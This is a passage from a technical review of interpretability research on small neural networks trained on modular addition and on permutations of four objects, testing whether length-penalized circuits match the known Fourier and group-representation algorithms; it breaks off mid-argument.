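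The length-penalized networks concatenate the two embeddings and have no attention, so neither model closely matches them. Zhong and colleagues also trained a perceptron of this kind, with one hidden layer. Its distance irrelevance was generally very high, and its logits resembled the Clock's but did not quite match them.

When a network joins the embeddings, each hidden neuron can receive cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) with its own phases φ and ψ. The Pizza's factor then becomes |cos((w(a−b) + φ − ψ)/2)|, so different neurons are weak at different values of a − b. If the phases vary independently, these weak spots even out over many neurons, and the total approaches the Clock formula without any attention head multiplying anything. Wang and colleagues proved that ReLU neurons with such random phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the hidden layer widens. The network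 would look like a Clock on both measurements, although each neuron works much as it does in a Pizza.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the measurements mainly detect whether φ and ψ are equal. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59. Perceptrons that add the embeddings had high symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, while those that concatenate them had the reverse. The two kinds of transformer fell between these extremes and overlapped, so neither measurement could always distinguish them.

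They also argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency vary in only two dimensions and fill a disc, as the midpoints do. If the phases are independent, the inputs vary in four dimensions and form a torus, the surface made by pairing every point of one circle with every point of another. In Zhong and colleagues' own Model B, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation at frequency 21, as in a Pizza.

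This is good evidence that transformers with ordinary attention rely on discs much more than the Clock account suggests, but it doesn't support the claim that the Clock never occurs in practice. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in these transformers respond to a wave in a + b before the ReLU step, and Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that multiply waves. The two kinds of transformer also differed clearly in average symmetricity, though individual networks overlapped.

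### One procedure behind the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the perceptrons run the same algorithm in a broader sense, because they all follow one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem breaks a problem into smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers without common factors. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both.

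A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbours on a circle of some frequency. At frequency 4, where numbers that differ by 15 are neighbours, an approximate coset around 11 is

{40, 55, 11, 26, 41}.

A neuron with a wave at frequency 4 can only give these numbers similar values, whereas a coset neuron would give them equal values. In the abstract procedure, neurons at each frequency add support for approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the output layer sums this support. A number with strong support at every frequency is the answer.

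The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus n. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of m waves of equal height, with frequencies drawn at random. They estimate that the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n. For n = 59, five frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance of a margin above 0.78. A modulus ten times as large needs two or three more frequencies. The derivation approximates the cosines near their peaks, so the formula is more of an estimate than a strict bound.

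Measurements by McCracken and colleagues support the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. They trained perceptrons with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. When they replaced the inputs to the neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100 percent over a large range of learning rates and weight decays. With modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, networks preferred frequencies that produce them. This preference is the most specific support for the comparison, since a growing number of frequencies would fit other descriptions of the Fourier algorithm equally well.

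McCracken and colleagues' theorem that first-layer neurons fire only on approximate cosets adds less than it seems to. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, and they acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies the theorem. Their main finding is that the neurons are close to sinusoidal. The name also obscures a difference from the exact theorem. Without the remainder modulo 13, the exact method leaves 13 candidates tied, whereas a single perfect wave modulo 59 already puts the correct answer first, and the other waves only increase its lead.

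Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm therefore depends on the level at which we compare them. They take different steps, so a Pizza with few circles fails on pairs that a Clock gets right. But both use a few waves to narrow down the answer, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. He et al. also found a procedure that survives a change of steps. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with various other functions, without retraining, the network still answered perfectly.

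McCracken and colleagues also hope to unite addition with permutations at the level of the procedure. Stander and colleagues had found exact cosets in networks trained on permutations. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition, so the extension to other groups remains their conjecture.

### One network, several explanations

Researchers could disagree about which procedure two networks follow even if the networks had identical weights and so took identical steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a perceptron small enough to search exhaustively. The perceptron has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true.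 Another checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in both directions, from network to algorithm and from algorithm to network. Starting from the network, they listed its parts, or circuits, and found many that on their own gave the right answer for every input. For a single circuit, they found several ways to assign logical operations to its neurons, each consistent with every value the neurons took.

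They started with only two candidate algorithms and tested each using interchange interventions. An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one input's computation into another's, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether their outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the same network.

XOR has only four inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, so a wrong explanation can easily fit them all. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 input pairs with 59 logits each, so a wrong formula is much less likely to match every logit by accident. A wrong explanation can still seem to fit on larger tasks, though, as the dispute over S₅ showed.

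### Tests for the length-penalized circuits

An explanation of the length-penalized circuits should therefore pass several tests that probe different levels:

- The spectrum of each embedding neuron tests the features. For addition, this means measuring how much of a neuron's variation falls at its strongest frequency. Random values would put about 14 percent there, so a much higher share indicates a wave. For S₄, the irreps take the place of the frequencies.
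- Coset concentration, the measure C_H that Stander and colleagues used, tests whether a neuron in the S₄ network sorts permutations into cosets, which the spectrum alone can't settle.
- Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance test the steps of the addition network. A perceptron that joins its embeddings tends to look like a Clock anyway, so the comparison should be with networks of the same design trained without the length penalty.
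- Ablation tests whether the network relies on the proposed circuit, provided that the explanation predicts the damage in advance. A Pizza reduced to its circle at frequency 3, for example, should fail on pairs that differ by about 10 or 49, such as 40 and 30, and do best on pairs of equal numbers. A drop in accuracy by itself would show only that the removed part mattered.

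## Is the length-penalized circuit for addition modulo 59 the known Fourier algorithm?

The length-penalized network for addition modulo 59 appears to represent numbers as the Fourier algorithm requires, at least in two of its three modules, but nobody has measured how it combines the numbers. The network has 32-dimensional embeddings and two hidden layers. Liu and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the addition table using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and it reached 100 percent accuracy.

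### Three modules

In the drawing, the trained network looks like a tree with three roots in the embedding layer. Liu and colleagues label these modules A, B and C. When they plotted the values of the embedding neurons, the 59 numbers formed a circle on two neurons in A, another circle on two neurons in B, and a bow tie on three neurons in C. The network therefore seems to rely on only seven of its 32 embedding neurons.

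They then removed one module at a time:

| Module removed | Accuracy | Correct pairs out of 3,481 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3,481 |
| A | 15.25% | 531 |
| B | 29.33% | 1,021 |
| C | 33.67% | 1,172 |

Guessing would be right 1.7 percent of the time. The paper reports only percentages, and the counts assume that these refer to the whole table of 3,481 pairs. This is fairly safe, because each percentage matches a whole number of those pairs and none matches a whole number of training or test pairs.

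Liu and colleagues also measured how modular the networks are, using Newman's method, which compares the share of connections within groups of neurons with the share expected by chance. Over five random seeds, the score for modular addition averaged 0.194 without a penalty, 0.435 with L1 alone and 0.535 with BIMT. L1 alone produced about 70 percent of the increase seen with BIMT. But the score is weak evidence about the algorithm, because rotating the embedding would make the modules less distinct without changing the network's answers.

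### Circles and a bow tie

Modules A and B match what researchers found in ordinarily trained networks, except that the circles lie directly on pairs of neurons, an arrangement that an L1 penalty favours.

A circle in a plot does not quite prove that there is a single frequency, because the 59 points could lie on it in any order. Adding angles works only if each number is the same fraction of a turn from the one before. A Fourier transform of the two neurons would show whether this is so, but Liu and colleagues published no spectrum and named no frequencies. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular only if the strongest frequency in each of its first four principal components accounted, on average, for at least 99.5 percent of that component's variation.

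Module C's bow tie needs at least two frequencies, so the module can't be a single circle. If its neurons all carried waves of the same frequency, the points would lie on a flat ellipse, whatever the phases. The simplest example of a bow tie is the curve (cos θ, sin 2θ), a figure eight. Replacing sin 2θ with sin 3θ would give three lobes, so the shape suggests that one frequency is twice the other. On this curve, numbers about half a turn apart can land almost on the same spot near the crossing, and the third neuron could separate them. These are all inferences from the shape of a plot.

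If module C does mix frequencies, Liu and colleagues' claim that the embedding consists of "three different faithful group representations" is too strong. In a representation on three neurons, a single 3×3 matrix would have to move each number's point to the next number's point. Since 59 such moves return to the start, the points would have to lie on a flat ellipse. Module C may still give every number its own point, but no single matrix would move each point to the next.

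Such shapes also occur without a length penalty, as in the looping curves that Zhong and colleagues saw. Their perceptrons that joined the embeddings were more likely to be non-circular than those that added them.

Their Model A even shows why a network might pair a frequency with its double. Each of its three main circles came with a weaker one at twice the frequency. The midpoint of a and b on this second circle is

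cos(w(a−b)) · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))),

where w belongs to the main circle. The angle is already the required one, so the network doesn't have to double it. The factor cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1 when a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, which is where the Pizza is weakest. Subtracting this term therefore strengthens the answer where it most needs help. In Model A the benefit was small, since the main circles alone were almost enough. Module C might combine two frequencies for the same reason, but a network with separate weights for a and b has other ways to avoid the weakness.

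### What removing a module should do

If the three modules were perfect waves added together, the network would still get every answer right after losing one. The frequencies 1, 4 and 16 again serve as an illustration:

| Waves left | Closest wrong answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 16 | 15 steps away | 1.12 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 step away | 0.095 |
| 4 and 16 | 15 steps away | 0.095 |
| 1 and 16 | 4 steps away | 0.23 |

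The margin shrinks to between a twelfth and a fifth of its original size but stays positive for every pair. Other choices of frequency give similar results. By the formula of McCracken and colleagues, the margin modulo 59 has at least a 50% chance of exceeding about 0.23 with three random frequencies and about 0.04 with two.

The real network fell to between 15 and 34 percent, so it can't be an ideal sum of three waves. Either its logits contain errors larger than the remaining margin, or the final layers do something other than add the modules.

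Errors of a plausible size could explain much of the drop. If they can favour a wrong answer by up to about 0.3, the complete circuit in the table would still be right every time, because its margin is 1.12. With only frequencies 1 and 4, however, the two neighbours of the correct answer are 0.095 behind it and the next answers are 0.36 behind, so the errors could put any of the top three answers first. The network would then be right perhaps a third of the time, close to the measured 29 and 34 percent.

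The 15 percent after removing A is harder to explain this way, because it would require about seven candidates and therefore errors nearly as large as the full margin. A's wave may be taller than the other two, so removing it has a larger effect.

An error of 0.3 can easily arise in a small circuit. The absolute values in a rough Pizza, for example, miss the ideal wave by up to 0.17 per circle. The damage here is still severe. Zhong and colleagues got 32.8 percent from Model A with only one circle left, about the same as the length-penalized network got with two modules.

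If the damaged network's answers depended only on a + b, it would be right for all 59 pairs with a given sum or for none of them, so the number of correct pairs would be a multiple of 59. The same would be true if its success depended only on a − b, as it does in an exact Pizza. The count is 9 × 59 without A, but it isn't a multiple of 59 without B or without C. In those two cases, the errors depend on more than the sum alone or the difference alone, perhaps because unwanted waves in a and b have not fully cancelled.

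A network that uses the Fourier algorithm can collapse like this. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, where 15 frequencies are available. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer and removed the strongest, with these results for their ordinarily trained networks:

| Strongest frequencies removed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
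|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% |

They fitted a sum of waves in a + b − c to the logits on the training pairs, and that sum alone answered every new pair correctly. But in their comparison of learning methods, such sums explained only 57 percent of the variation in these networks' logits. The remaining variation does no harm in the complete network, but it can determine the answer once enough of the waves are removed.

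The method of removal also matters, and Liu and colleagues don't describe theirs. Setting a module's neurons to zero removes their average effect as well as the part that varies from pair to pair, and the remaining modules may rely on that average much as they rely on a bias. Fixing each neuron at its average activity avoids this problem. The two methods can give different results. In some of their networks, Sager and colleagues found 20 to 50 neurons that were active on every input. Setting these neurons to zero changed the logits a great deal, while fixing them at their average changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

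### Are the modules voting?

Liu and colleagues read the removals as cooperation "similar to majority voting for error correction". The results fit cooperation well but voting badly.

If each of the three modules voted for one answer and the answer with the most votes won, the complete network would need at least two correct votes on every pair to always be right. After any one module was removed, at least one of the other two would therefore be right on each pair. If a coin toss settled ties, accuracy would be at least 50 percent whichever module was removed, and the three results would average at least 67 percent, but the measured results average 26 percent.

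This network needs all of its modules. In that respect it is closer to the Chinese remainder theorem, where losing one remainder leaves several answers possible, than to majority voting, which corrects errors because it has more votes than it needs.

He and colleagues use "majority voting" in a looser sense that would suit an additive circuit. Their "voters" are single neurons that contribute scores, not modules that choose answers. Their networks have about 47 neurons for each frequency, with nearly equal strengths and evenly spread phases, so the unwanted terms cancel. The neurons inside each module of the length-penalized network could cancel unwanted terms in a similar way, though there are far fewer of them.

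Liu and colleagues report, without giving counts, that networks trained from other random seeds usually had an odd number of modules, and they take this as support for voting. An odd number prevents ties in a yes-or-no vote, but logits are continuous scores that almost never tie, so a sum of waves works equally well with three or four modules. The number would also usually be odd if most networks happened to have three modules for reasons unrelated to voting.

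### Three neurons feeding one

A more promising regularity in the reruns is a motif, repeated many times, in which three neurons in the first hidden layer connect to a single neuron in the second. Liu and colleagues don't explain it. Three happens to be the smallest number of ReLU neurons that can turn two waves into a function that depends almost entirely on a + b.

Let the three neurons have the same frequency, with phases a third of a turn apart that run in opposite directions for a and b. For j = 0, 1 and 2, neuron j receives

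x_j = cos(wa + 2πj/3) + cos(wb − 2πj/3)
= 2cos(w(a+b)/2) · cos(w(a−b)/2 + 2πj/3).

The three inputs always add up to zero. Their positive parts therefore add up to half the total of their absolute values:

ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) = |cos(w(a+b)/2)| · S,

where S is the sum of the three values |cos(w(a−b)/2 + 2πj/3)|. S always lies between √3 ≈ 1.73 and 2, so the difference a − b barely affects the result. With one neuron, the corresponding factor can fall to zero. Two neurons don't solve the problem, because their inputs cancel only if one is the negative of the other, and then both vanish at the same values of a − b.

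So a neuron in the second hidden layer that adds the three outputs with equal weights would receive a single smooth bump in a + b. Shifting the phases moves the bump, and a few such neurons could supply the waves that the output layer needs. The circuit would be a very small version of the known Fourier algorithm, with three neurons doing the averaging that wide networks spread over dozens.

This calculation shows only what the motif could do. The evidence for the motif is a pattern of lines in drawings, without published phases or activities, and the paper doesn't say that the network uses ReLU. If the network does use the motif, the phases for a in each group of three should be a third of a turn apart, and those for b should have the same spacing in the opposite order. Anyone with the trained weights could check this.

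### How much the circuit varies

The removal results come from a single three-module network, and the details of these circuits are sensitive to small changes in the initial weights. Liu and colleagues started several runs from the same initial weights plus a little random noise. Even with noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁶, the connections from the second hidden layer to the logits differed considerably, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. Different seeds produced more varied networks, still with tree-like structures. Accuracy was stable, averaging 100.0 percent over five seeds.

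Liu and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation and leave open whether the changes are "superficial" or "fundamental". Some could well be superficial, because a tiny difference in the weights can change which of two nearly equal swaps BIMT makes, and that swap affects the penalties for the rest of training. The output neurons can also move, so the last layer has many possible layouts.

Comparing drawings of the circuits can't distinguish a new layout from a new algorithm. Comparing logits is better, but logits also vary between networks that use the same algorithm. Sager and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.446 between the logits of networks that differed only in their initial weights, although all of them passed the tests for a Fourier computation. A fair comparison would check whether each network uses single frequencies and matching phases, and would ignore which frequencies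 those are.

### Which steps does the network take?

The steps between the embeddings and the logits remain unknown. For modular addition, Liu and colleagues did not publish hidden-neuron activations, a fit of the logits to a formula, or either of the two measurements that distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

Those measurements would probably favour the Clock, as they tend to when a perceptron concatenates its embeddings. The perceptrons of Sager and colleagues also take the two inputs concatenated, though as one-hot vectors without a shared embedding. Their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the 0.17 of Model A. Adding the Pizza formula to the fit improved the explained variation by at most 0.12 percentage points. A network built from the three-neuron motif would probably also look like a Clock, since S hardly varies with a − b, even though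 its neurons only add waves and set negative values to zero.

Fitting the final logits could also mislead because weaker waves can mask the main step. In one of the transformers that Yip and colleagues studied, the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula 86 percent. When they kept only what the absolute-value part of ReLU contributed, the Pizza explained 99 percent and the Clock 85 percent. The main step was a Pizza, but weaker waves at other frequencies, chiefly the second-strongest in each neuron, made the total look like a Clock. If module C does contain a frequency and its double, the same could happen in the length-penalized network, so the contributions of A, B and C need separate fits.

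It is also unclear whether the modules stay separate up to the logits. If each neuron in the second hidden layer takes input from at most one module, the logits are exactly the sum of one contribution from each of the three modules and a bias, because the last layer only adds. If some neurons mix modules, removing A also changes what those neurons pass on from B and C, so accuracy could fall sharply even if every wave were accurate. Comparing the full logits with the sum of the modules' separate contributions would distinguish the two cases.

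A matched network is missing as well. For their networks trained without a penalty or with L1 alone, Liu and colleagues reported only accuracy and modularity. Every other comparison changes something besides the penalty:

| Ordinarily trained network | Modulus | Share of table used for training | Other differences from the BIMT network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 30% | Attention, one hidden layer |
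| Transformers of Zhong and colleagues | 59 | 80% | Attention (fixed in Model A), one hidden layer |
| Joined-embedding perceptron of Zhong and colleagues | 59 | 80% | One hidden layer, embeddings of 256 numbers |
| Perceptron of Sager and colleagues | 31 | 60% | No shared embedding, 256 neurons per hidden layer |

The joined-embedding perceptron is closest to the BIMT network in task and training. Zhong and colleagues trained it with the same learning rate and number of steps as the BIMT experiment, but with strong weight decay in place of the length penalty. They left its analysis to future work, so it has no worked-out algorithm to compare with. The perceptrons of Sager and colleagues have a better-understood algorithm and the same number of hidden layers as the BIMT network, but they were trained on a different modulus with less data and have no embedding table.

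### Verdict at each level

| Level | Same as the known Fourier algorithm? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Yes, as far as the answers go | 100% accuracy over five seeds |
| Features | Very likely for A and B; probably a mixture of waves for C | Plots of the embeddings, without a spectrum |
| Steps | Unknown | None published; the three-to-one motif fits a Fourier circuit |
| Procedure | Probably | Several coarse representations of the numbers, all of which the network needs |

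The verdict on features is the firmest of the last three, because a network that didn't use waves would be unlikely to produce a circle on two neurons. The length penalty also helped most clearly at this level, by placing the circles on individual neurons. The verdict on procedure rests partly on the lack of a good alternative, since exact cosets are useless modulo a prime and strict majority voting conflicts with the removal results. That verdict could still be wrong if C's bow tie turns out to be used differently.

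Identifying the circuit's steps should not take much computing. The modular addition notebook in KindXiaoming's repository runs on an ordinary processor, usually in minutes and at most in hours. One could train networks with the full penalty, with L1 alone and with neither, then take Fourier transforms of their embeddings and hidden neurons to see whether all three kinds of training lead to the same waves and phases.

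## Is the length-penalized circuit for permutations of four objects the known group algorithm?

The length-penalized network for S₄ represents permutations using irreducible representations (irreps), as ordinarily trained networks do. Liu and colleagues matched its embedding to a single 3×3 representation, but their measurements and the character table imply that it uses at least three irreps. How the hidden layers combine them is unknown.

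The training settings were the same as for addition, and accuracy again averaged 100.0 percent over five seeds. The modularity score in Liu and colleagues' journal version averaged 0.129 without a penalty, 0.371 with L1 alone and 0.634 with BIMT, the highest score among their eight tasks. L1 alone produced about half of the increase, compared with 70 percent for addition.

### Nine active neurons

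In the drawing of the trained network, only nine of the 32 embedding neurons have visible connections. One of them, neuron 22, is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Each of the other eight, divided by its largest value, is close to zero for some permutations and close to +1 or −1 for the rest. Liu and colleagues link these eight to subgroups and cosets.

The sign neuron rules out the match that Liu and colleagues draw between the nine neurons and the nine entries of a 3×3 matrix. They say that the nine neurons are "exactly agreeing" with the idea that networks learn representations, and the journal version repeats this. But the sign function is orthogonal to every matrix entry of both three-dimensional irreps, so at most eight of the neurons could come from one of them. The nine entries are independent functions, so eight neurons can't supply them all. An embedding with the sign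 and a full copy of a three-dimensional irrep would need ten active neurons.

Not all the known algorithms need nine neurons. Multiplying matrices takes all nine entries, but the comparison circuit that Wu and colleagues found in S₅ networks needs only the products of the matrices with one fixed vector v. For a three-dimensional irrep, these products give three functions for the left input and three for the right, with one function, vᵀρ(g)v, in both sets. The length-penalized network uses the same embedding table for both inputs, so five neurons would be enough for such a circuit, or six with the sign.

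The count also comes from a single network. Liu and colleagues don't report how many embedding neurons stayed active with other seeds.

### What the neurons respond to

The preprint's appendix shows the neurons on a Cayley graph, a diagram with one point for each permutation and arrows for multiplication by chosen elements. Red arrows stand for 4123, which moves all four objects in a cycle, and blue arrows for 2314, which cycles three of them. Four red arrows in a row lead back to the start, so they form six squares. The blue arrows form eight triangles.

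Liu and colleagues describe the patterns in words, and for three of the neurons the description is enough to work out the irreps:

| Neuron | Pattern on the graph | Irreps it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | +1 on even permutations, −1 on odd ones | Sign |
| 14 | +1 on the inside square, −1 on the outside square | Standard × sign |
| 15 | +1 on the inside octagon, −1 on the outside octagon | Standard × sign |
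| 8 and 10 | Moving 8 along the blue arrows gives 10 | Same for both, but unknown |
| 11, 12, 13 and 16 | Similar, up to translations and rotations | Probably the same for all four, but unknown |

The last column is not in the paper. Its entries for neurons 8 and 10 hold because multiplying every permutation by a fixed element doesn't change which irreps a function contains, but the entries for neurons 14 and 15 need a longer argument.

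### Neuron 14

Each red square is a coset of the subgroup {1234, 2341, 3412, 4123}, which the four-cycle generates. Neuron 14 is +1 on one square, −1 on another and 0 on the remaining four, so it is constant on each coset.

Stander and colleagues proved that a function constant on the cosets of a subgroup can contain an irrep only if the subgroup's matrices leave some direction in that irrep unmoved. The number of independent unmoved directions is the average of the character over the subgroup:

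| Irrep | 1234 | 2341 | 3412 | 4123 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Standard × sign | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

*Standard representation of symmetric group:S4*, a page of the online group theory reference Groupprops, also lists the trace of the standard irrep for each permutation. These traces add up to zero, so neuron 14 contains nothing of the standard irrep, which is the tetrahedral representation that Liu and colleagues compared with the embedding.

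The trivial and two-dimensional irreps also drop out. Suppose the inside square contains 1234. The outside square is then {2143, 1432, 4321, 3214}, the only square not joined to the inside one by a blue arrow. Read around a circle, the four rows in the inside square all have the order 1-2-3-4, and the four in the outside square have the reverse order. Neuron 14 would therefore distinguish one circular order from its reverse and not respond to the other four circular orders.

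Functions from the trivial, sign and two-dimensional irreps don't change when a permutation is multiplied by a double swap. Neuron 14 is +1 on two of the permutations 1234, 2143, 3412 and 4321, which differ by double swaps, and −1 on the other two. The same is true in the other set of four on which it is active. It therefore has zero overlap with all three irreps, which leaves only the standard irrep multiplied by the sign. Choosing a different inside square would give the same result.

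In this irrep, the 24 permutations are the rotations of a cube, with the four objects as its long diagonals. The six squares correspond to the cube's faces. Neuron 14 is +1 if a rotation leaves the top face on top, −1 if the face moves to the bottom and 0 if it moves to a side. This value is exactly one entry of the rotation matrix.

Liu and colleagues say the patterns of neurons 14 and 15 are both closed under the red arrows, but for neuron 15 this is true only of the two octagons together. Some red arrows lead from one octagon to the other and change the neuron's value from +1 to −1. But each octagon consists of two cosets of the same cyclic subgroup, formed by multiplying on the other side, so the argument for neuron 14 applies again, and neuron 15 combines two entries from the same irrep.

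These results assume that the graph has the nested layout its description suggests, with a square, two octagons and another square accounting for all 4 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 24 permutations. Checking the appendix figure, or better the embedding values, would confirm or refute this.

### How much the tetrahedron explains

In the same appendix, Liu and colleagues tested the match with the tetrahedral representation by fitting weighted sums of its nine matrix entries to the nine neurons. The best fit left 0.56 of the embedding's total squared size unexplained, and they concluded that "at least some extent of non-linearity is at play".

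Their fit also allowed a change of coordinates in the tetrahedral matrices, but the weights can absorb any such change, so the problem is ordinary linear regression, which has only one minimum value. Getting the same figure from 100 random starting points is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The figure of 0.56 is the share of the embedding that lies outside the standard irrep.

It is also close to what a random embedding would give. The nine matrix entries span nine of the 24 dimensions of functions on the group, so they would explain about 9/24 of a random embedding and leave 0.625 ± 0.05 unexplained. The learned embedding is clearly not random, but this test gives little reason to single out the standard irrep.

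A poor fit to one irrep is also weak evidence of non-linearity. The sign of a permutation is the determinant of its standard matrix, which is a non-linear function of the entries. Neurons 14, 15 and 22 are therefore non-linear in the entries of the standard matrices, but like every function on the group, they are linear in the entries of all five irreps together.

The remaining 44 percent lies in the standard irrep. It must come from the other six neurons, because neurons 14, 15 and 22 contribute nothing to it. The embedding therefore contains parts of the sign irrep, the standard irrep and the standard irrep multiplied by the sign.

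Many mixtures of irreps would give an unexplained share of 0.56. For example, if all nine neurons were equally strong, with four entirely in the standard irrep and five entirely outside it, the share would be 5/9, or 0.556. The four similar neurons, 11, 12, 13 and 16, would be the natural candidates for the standard irrep. The plots can't confirm this because they scale every neuron to the same range, which hides their relative strengths. Repeating the regression for each neuron separately, on each of the five irreps, would settle the question.

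### Why the L1 penalty favours zeros

Liu and colleagues also measured how sparse the embedding is by its effective dimension, the number of equally large values that would have the same entropy as the actual ones. The learned embedding's effective dimension was about 80, compared with 108, 120 and 153 for three versions of the tetrahedral representation. From this they inferred that "probably no single truthful representation can reach that sparsity" ("truthful" here means faithful).

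But one can if the tetrahedron's corners are at alternate corners of a cube. Its rotations and reflections then only permute the cube's three axes and reverse some of them, so each matrix has a single +1 or −1 in every row and zeros elsewhere. Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S4* lists generating matrices of this form for both three-dimensional irreps. The 24 matrices have 24 × 3 = 72 non-zero entries, all of the same size, so the effective dimension is 72, compared with 80 for the learned embedding.

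An L1 penalty would favour this version. For any unit vectors u and v and a three-dimensional irrep ρ, the squares of the entries uᵀρ(g)v over the 24 permutations add up to 8. With random directions, the absolute values average ½ and add up to about 12. Along the axes of the cube, eight values are ±1 and the rest are zero, so the absolute values add up to only 8. This is the smallest possible total, because each absolute value is at most 1 and therefore at least as large as its square.

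The L1 penalty can therefore explain why the neurons have so many zeros, but not why the network learned one three-dimensional irrep rather than the other. The two irreps' entries differ only in sign, so the penalty on the embedding is the same for both.

The zeros don't show that the network learned a new algorithm, either. Rotating the embedding of an ordinarily trained S₄ network can produce the same zeros if that embedding contains a complete three-dimensional irrep.

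Addition modulo 59 offers no such savings. A wave crosses zero at two points half a turn apart. Because 59 is odd, no two of the numbers are half a turn apart, so at most one of the wave's 59 values can be exactly zero. For a wave of height 1, the absolute values add up to about 37.6 and the squares add up to 29.5.

A composite modulus can be different. Modulo 60, the wave at frequency 15 repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0. It depends only on the remainder modulo 4, so it is constant on cosets. Half of its values are zero, and the L1 penalty on this wave and its matching sine is 21 percent lower than on a typical pair of waves. For waves that depend only on the remainder modulo 3 or modulo 5, the penalty is at most 2 percent lower.

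If sparsity favours cosets, length-penalized networks should use frequency 15 more often than networks trained in the same way without the penalty. This comparison is needed because ordinary training may also favour exact cosets, as McCracken and colleagues found modulo 66. Modulus 66 would be a good control because it has useful subgroups but is not divisible by 4, so none of its waves is zero half of the time. Liu and colleagues trained only on modulus 59, so they did not test this prediction.

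### Comparison with ordinarily trained networks

The sign neuron is the clearest point of agreement, because Stander and colleagues found sign neurons in every network they trained on S₅ and S₆. Their networks also often mixed several subgroups, some of which appeared in only one or two neurons, so the variety of patterns in the length-penalized network is not unusual.

Neuron 14 shares another feature with the S₅ neurons. Its subgroup allows two nontrivial irreps, but the neuron contains only one of them, like the D₁₀ neurons in S₅. Stander and colleagues suspected that this was related to maximizing the margin.

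Every network in their study also had at least a few neurons that sorted permutations by the position of a single object. Apart from a constant, such neurons contain only the standard irrep. If the length-penalized network has any, they must be among the six neurons whose irreps are unknown.

In S₅, each neuron took only a few values, which favoured the coset account over the matrix account. The same kind of evidence doesn't distinguish the two accounts in S₄, because neuron 14 is both a matrix entry and a coset function.

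This ambiguity depends on the group. If every matrix in an irrep has one non-zero entry per row, the matrices permute the axes and can carry any axis to any other. The permutations that keep a given axis in place then form a subgroup with as many cosets as there are axes. S₄ has a subgroup with three cosets, the eight permutations on which neuron 14 is not zero. The four-dimensional irreps of S₅ would need a subgroup of 30 elements, which S₅ does not have, so their matrices cannot all have this form.

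The two groups also studied neurons in different layers. Stander and colleagues examined what hidden neurons receive from the left and right inputs, while Liu and colleagues plotted the embedding. A hidden neuron can add the values of several embedding neurons, so its inputs may take more values than the embedding's +1, −1 and 0.

The number of levels matters for composing permutations. The S₅ example had a different value for each of its five cosets, but neuron 14 has just three values for six cosets. If the inside square contains 1234, its values for a and b constrain its value for the product ab as follows:

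| Value for a | Value for b | Value for ab |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 or −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +1, −1 or 0 |

In the last row, neuron 14 doesn't determine the value of the composition. It is zero for both 2134 and 1243, but composing 2134 with itself gives 1234, which has the value +1, while composing 2134 with 1243 gives 2143, which has the value −1. This happens for 256 of the 576 pairs, and the other neurons have to determine the value for those pairs.

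### What combining representations could mean

Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network combines several sparse representations "in a clever way" that makes the result even sparser while keeping accuracy perfect. Their argument from sparsity fails because a single representation can be sparser than the learned embedding. The mixture of irreducible representations is better evidence that the network combines representations.

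The conjecture can't be tested as it stands, because any embedding combines representations in some sense. A testable version must specify what the network does with each representation and what should happen when one is removed.

It could, for instance, add characters, much as addition networks add waves. Suppose that the logit of each answer c is a sum of characters of abc⁻¹, with equal weights:

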